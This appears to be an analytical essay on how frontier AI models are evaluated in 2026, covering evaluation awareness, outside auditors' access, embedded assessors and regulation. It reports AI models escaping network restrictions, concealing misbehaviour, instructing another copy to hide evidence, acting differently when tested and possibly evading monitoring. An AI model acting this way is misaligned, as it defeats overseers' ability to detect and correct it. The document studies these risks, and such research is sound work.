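The incidents changed how the companies ran their tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use more widely for its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Evaluators of such agents now have to ask whether a test is safe to run as well as accurate.

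Making a test safer may also make it less accurate. The obvious precautions are to cut the agent off from the internet, replace outside companies with imitations and watch it closely, but each gives the agent another clue that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently because of it. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, and had told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." According to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning text also contained a good deal about the evaluation environment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of evaluation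 awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. He adds that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests, though it did not always write that it had.

The effect on a measurement is easy to work out. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. If it misbehaves at a rate $r_a$ when it is aware and $r_u$ when it isn't, the evaluator observes

$$r_{test} = q\,r_a + (1-q)\,r_u$$

Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and in 5% of the others. If it recognises three-quarters of the tests, the evaluator measures a rate of 2%, while the rate for users whose requests don't look like tests is 5%. If the next version recognises 95% of the tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate drops to 1.2%. The developer could report a 40% improvement even though the rate for those users is still 5%.

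After testing Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating and concealment were easy to spot, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch worse behaviour too. If later models showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

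An evaluator can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test and calculate the two rates separately. This misses cases where the model recognizes the test but doesn't write that down. The comparison is also unfair if the runs that reveal the test are the ones with the most tempting traps. With white-box access, an evaluator can instead change the model's internal activity so that the model stops treating the situation as a test.

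Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, show that such methods may be suppressing two different things. They sorted the reasoning of an open model, Qwen3-32B, by whether it said the user was testing its ability to follow instructions or testing its boundaries. On FORTRESS, a dataset for testing safeguards, reasoning of the first kind predicted higher compliance with the request, by 24 to 46 percentage points. The figures are correlations from one fairly small model, and a request that looks like an exercise may be easier to comply with. But an evaluator who suppressed all awareness of being tested could raise or lower compliance, depending on which kind was more common, and would not know which result was closer to ordinary use.

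### Models that recognise the user

A model may also react to who its user is. Agent software often puts the user's email address in the text the model reads, and some models can identify an author from writing style alone. In a study published in August 2026 by Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested how models behave when the user appears to be a recognised AI researcher or to belong to certain AI organisations. The models could then report less confidence about their own behaviour, show less suspicion of potentially harmful requests, and more often reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 5 was among the models affected.

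The study covered 280 identities, four tasks and 24 models, according to the newsletter *Models Notice Who Is Asking* (High Learning Rate, 2026). The shifts for famous people in AI were small but statistically significant, and they often persisted when the model didn't mention recognising anyone. They varied between models and individuals. For any one model and task, about 14 of the 280 identities would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so a shift across the whole group of researchers is better evidence than a shift for one name.

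Even small shifts matter to evaluators, because many of them are people the model may recognize. A researcher who tests a model from her work account may find it less suspicious of harmful requests than a stranger would, and report a weakness that depends partly on who she is. To check for this, she can adapt the paired tests that economists use to detect hiring discrimination, running each task under her own name, under an unknown name and with no name, and comparing the results.

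### Realistic tests or real use

Evaluators disagree about whether they can make tests realistic enough. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared human-written questions with machine-generated ones and found the human questions much more diverse. It expects tests built on generated questions to underestimate how varied real users are, and probably to misrepresent how models behave with them. The simulated patients in the Oxford chatbot study had the same fault. Evaluators can fix this by collecting questions from people or, where privacy allows, by replaying real sessions.

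Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic, arguing that without a change of course, evaluators should assume that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. His conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since a model that showed more signs of awareness may still miss a well-disguised test. But it is hard for an evaluator to prove that the disguise worked, because a model that recognised the test and kept quiet would leave the same record as one that was fooled. METR thinks that no traditional test before release can establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring, and that finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

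Observing real use avoids the need to disguise tests, and it also reveals problems with the choice of tasks. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that tests a machine can score favour clear-cut tasks over the messier work of a real job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that agents there manage much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

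OpenAI's figures give some idea of the size of the gap. Its agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of tasks that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%. These figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a November report on the Russian technology site iXBT. If each group of tasks is placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, METR's equation gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in the later data. This is rapid growth, but the later figure is still far below the 16-hour limit of METR's old suite. The 80% horizon, which Naam uses, barely changed, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in the later data, although this estimate extends the curves well outside the range of task lengths that OpenAI reported.

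Such figures have their own faults. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved. If they began to delegate harder work, the success rates understate the progress. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs but only 25% when they wrote code for running and serving models. Nobody outside the company can check what counted as a success.

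Epoch AI tried a method between a benchmark and observation by giving models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch knows what good work on these tasks looks like, but the results apply to one research institute, and another employer would have to repeat the exercise with its own work.

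METR has also studied AI from inside a developer. In the autumn of 2026, it spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using staff interviews and informal polls as well as benchmark scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. No test environment could produce this kind of estimate, but it is also easy to get wrong. The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

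## Outside evaluators at the frontier AI companies

Anthropic could redact METR's evidence because METR had gathered it inside the company. Outsiders testing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) usually depend on the developer in some such way, at least until the model is on sale. Models that anyone can download are the exception. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with their developers, and those of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement.

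### Who tests the models and who pays

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report that includes test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 of these cards. Companies ran 68% of them themselves. A few outside groups appear repeatedly in the rest, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The count depends on what evaluators and funders disclose, and on which outside tests companies choose to cite.

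Governments run some of the tests. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a team built up since November 2023 into one of the largest of its kind. Its job is to tell governments what risks the models pose. In the United States, NIST's CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Taxpayers fund both organizations, so they don't need money from the companies, though they still need the companies' cooperation.

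That cooperation has to include more access than an ordinary customer gets. *Early lessons* asks for the version of the model that the public will get, a "helpful only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch safeguards off and train the model further. Without this access, refusals can hide what a model can do. Suppose a cyberattack takes 30 steps, and a model can do all of them but has a 5% chance of refusing at each step, which ends the run. It would complete only 21% of its runs, and an evaluator might conclude that it lacked the skill, even though a criminal who got round the refusals could use it for the whole attack.

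UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack in April and May 2026. A model that completes such an attack shows it can carry out the steps on that network. How much this shows about its ability to attack a real company depends on what the testers included in the simulation, such as staff who notice an intruder and lock it out.

Non-profit groups such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, do much of the remaining work. They often have little time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It cut the scope of its test to fit. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator,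 told NPR that outside groups often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator who turns down four days to test a model may get none, and the company can release the model anyway.

Some companies pay their outside testers. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind paid outsiders for their time, then had its own experts review the material, rate the severity of any harm and write the reports. The outside testers therefore had no say in the severity ratings. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests, but did not name the testers.

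METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets access to their unreleased models and free use of products it would otherwise have to pay for. It has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a building with some of their staff, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with company employees. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

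### What companies do with the findings

Companies speak well of outside testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says it plays a "critical role" in safety. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (18 November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that companies act on the results. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, then narrowed the findings in stages.

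| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Of those, met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

The headline figure of 86% is 154 out of 179, not a share of the 1,120 findings, most of which reported no hazard of this sort. The second stage also limits the study to risks that companies chose to include in their frameworks, so a harm the frameworks omit would not count, however well an evaluator had documented it.

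A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and the company publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the evaluation. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen if asked in a rare language. If the company retrains its filter within a week but tells nobody, or mentions only "improved safeguards" in its release notes, the fix would not count. The company may keep quiet because describing the fix could help people get round it, or, less defensibly, to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit.

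A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the share of the 179 findings that companies really fixed, and *a* the share of those fixes that they documented and attributed. If every response that the study counted was a real fix, then

$$r \times a = \frac{25}{179} \approx 0.14$$

| Share of fixes that companies documented and attributed (*a*) | Share of findings fixed (*r*) |
|---|---|
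| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

Public records can't show which row is right. Researchers who studied New York's hiring law had the same problem with missing audits.

Several other things could make companies look less responsive than they are. A company might publish a careful argument that a finding was wrong, which is a reply but not a mitigation. The latest reports came out less than four months before the study did, so companies had much less time to respond to their findings than to those from 2023. ProPublica's COMPAS data had a similar problem, because it mixed people with different lengths of follow-up. One report can also contain many findings, so a single company that routinely says nothing could account for a good part of the 154.

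The count of 25 documented responses could also overstate how many problems were fixed, because a company can announce a new safeguard and credit the evaluator without solving the problem.

An evaluator could get a closer estimate of *r* by rerunning the original tests on the companies' current models. If the model now refuses the request in the rare language, the problem has been fixed, though not necessarily because of the report. Rerunning the tests takes little work if the first evaluator kept the prompts and scoring rules, but it is impossible if the company has withdrawn the special access that the test needed.

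Casper and his co-authors conclude only that there is "limited public evidence" that companies respond consistently and in ways that outsiders can verify and attribute. The figures support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that companies ignored 86% of serious findings. The weaker conclusion still matters because outside testing is supposed to give people something more reliable than a company's word, and when a company fixes a problem privately, people have to take its word that the problem is fixed.

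Governments did little with the findings either. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 hazard findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

### How much access is enough

Casper also led *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), an influential argument for giving evaluators more access. The paper points out that an evaluator who can only send prompts has to guess which ones will make a model fail. With white-box access, she can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use that to search for failures. She can also briefly train the model further. If a few examples are enough to make it good at something it seemed unable to do, the ability was probably there already. She can also examine the model's internal activity, as researchers do when they suppress evaluation awareness.

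They also wanted "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data, code and the results of internal tests. For some questions this is more useful than access to the parameters. An evaluator who wants to know whether a company's training rewarded cheating can look at what the training rewarded, which is much easier than inferring it from the finished model's behaviour.

The case against open-ended access is mostly about security. Anyone who copies a model's parameters can run it without its safeguards, and a helpful-only version could be as useful to a criminal who stole an evaluator's password as it is to the evaluator. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, to map types of access against the risks each creates. That approach makes sense because letting evaluators send more prompts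 is far less dangerous than giving them a copy of the parameters. A company that refuses to share the parameters on security grounds hasn't given a reason to refuse more prompts.

Confidentiality is a separate concern. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the tension between what evaluators need to know and what the owners of a proprietary system want to keep secret. Evaluators also have secrets, such as NIST's sealed test questions.

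Working on the company's premises solves part of this. The evaluator uses a company computer and nothing leaves the building, so the company can safely let her do much more than it would over the internet. But the company can also watch what she does, which is awkward if she is testing whether its staff follow their own rules.

Companies want to decide case by case when to involve outside evaluators. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then its safeguards. Outsiders may "complement and support" either stage "where appropriate", but the company being tested decides when that is.

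### Grading the depth of an audit

A company can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model whether they had four days and an ordinary account or four months and an office. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such evaluations. The levels range from an audit of limited length to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

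The grade describes the audit rather than the model. A company could earn a high grade and a bad report together, because a thorough audit may uncover serious problems that a superficial one might miss. Readers would have to look at both the grade and the report, much as they have to look at a miss rate and its interval.

Grades would also let a buyer or regulator ask for more scrutiny when the stakes are higher. A company with a modest chatbot might need only the lowest level, while one whose model can attack computer networks might need a higher one. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that AI currently gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. But accountants follow common rules that took decades to develop, and AI auditors still disagree about what to measure. Until they agree, two audits at the same level might have little in common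 except how much access the auditors had.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside them to check that they did. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that evaluators would have "employee-like access" at his company too.

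Within days, Anthropic announced its first embedded partner, Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. Accenture's evaluators may be honest, but the firm isn't independent, because it earns more from Anthropic's technology if customers trust that technology.

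On 29 September President Trump announced an accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces bad publicity but no legal penalty.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves four outside organisations, each with a different job. Much of the work concerns alignment, or whether a model acts as its developer intends.

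| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and probably the monitoring systems later | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, including those for deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
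| Goodfire | The models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four evaluators were good choices and is glad OpenAI has let them in, but he interprets the omission as a retreat from the promise. He hopes he is wrong and that the pilot leads to something closer to what Altman promised.

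Apollo will use this access to check four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it when used inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If OpenAI's monitoring would catch only one attempt in five, there is a 41% chance that four attempts would all go unnoticed, so a clean record would be weak evidence that no attempts had occurred. An outsider with an ordinary account couldn't check the third or fourth claim, because both concern what happens inside the company.

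METR can examine the records of a real training run, so it doesn't need to disguise a test to study behaviour that the model has already shown. Because it can choose which records to sample, it can estimate how often the model misbehaved in that run, with an interval around the estimate. The estimate won't cover other runs. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR said at the time that outside researchers would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

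### Who may talk to the evaluators

Most of the criticism concerned access to employees. OpenAI approves in advance which employees may speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

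OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who runs this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The restriction probably does less harm when evaluators are checking a specific claim than when they are looking for problems nobody has told them about. To check whether training rewarded cheating, Apollo needs the training records and someone who can explain them, but it would only learn that a team had skipped a safety check if someone on that team mentioned it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that having a million documents is as useless to them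 as having none.

Dismissals at OpenAI the previous month had made such conversations look risky. On 8 October three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, announced that the company had dismissed them. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. He wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

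OpenAI gave a different account the next day. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said that the breach went beyond what their letter described, that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It signed those contracts five weeks later, so Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR has not come true so far.

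OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation, and outsiders can't tell which account is right. If Korbak's description of his dismissal is accurate, OpenAI's employees don't know exactly what they are allowed to tell assessors. An employee on the approved list may then say less to an assessor than the rules allow, and the assessor will have no way to notice.

### Publication and capture

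Evaluators can't always publish what they know. Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz reports that if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing but would have to guess how serious it was.

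Other arrangements give companies more control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses exit clauses, which let a developer keep adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. Suppose 30 of 100 assessments find a serious problem, and developers use the clause in half of those cases. The public then sees 85 reports, of which 15, or 18%, describe a serious problem, although 30% of the assessments found one. The clause may persuade nervous companies to take part, but the published reports then understate how often assessments find serious problems.

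METR got better terms for its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information and let it publish without their approval. But the report notes that it omits some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't tell which conclusions lost support. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

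She also calls placing evaluators inside companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Nobody has yet measured this effect at an AI company. Rotating the evaluators would limit it, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems from scratch, which is hard in a six-week pilot.

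Money can also make an evaluator less independent, even without friendship. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire is helping OpenAI debug its training runs, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. This work may make the models safer, but Goodfire's judgement of them isn't independent, because it will partly be judging its own repairs.

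OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address what an evaluator might gain from a later job or contract, but not evaluators' small staffs. The team that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had six days on site and so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

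### What the law requires

To address the imbalance of power, Kokotajlo proposes a law that would require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. Rules in California and Europe do not go that far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and disclose outside evaluators' role in assessing a new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and NPR describes it as recommending that large developers use outside evaluators but not requiring it.

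ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would not show an assessor, but it begins only after something has gone wrong.

A badly designed audit law could make matters worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public. It cites New York's hiring law as too narrow in scope to change employers' practices much.

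Some newer proposals would directly address the gap that the Belfer Center study found. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes licensed evaluators who report to a public oversight body as well as to the company. The company would have to document and justify its response to each problem, and the evaluators would then test again, partly to check that the fix had not broken something else. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, while a business that uses the model would get only the findings relevant to its own use, without the developer's trade secrets. A fix that the company did not announce publicly would then count as a response, because the oversight body would know about it.

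*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluators let companies carry on until somebody else proves that a particular system is dangerous, when the companies should have to prove that it is safe. Drug regulation puts that burden on the manufacturer. But reversing the burden wouldn't remove the need for evaluators, because somebody would still have to check the company's proof. Their job would also be harder than it is now, since tests are much better at exposing a danger than at ruling one out. UK AISI says its own tests are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety.
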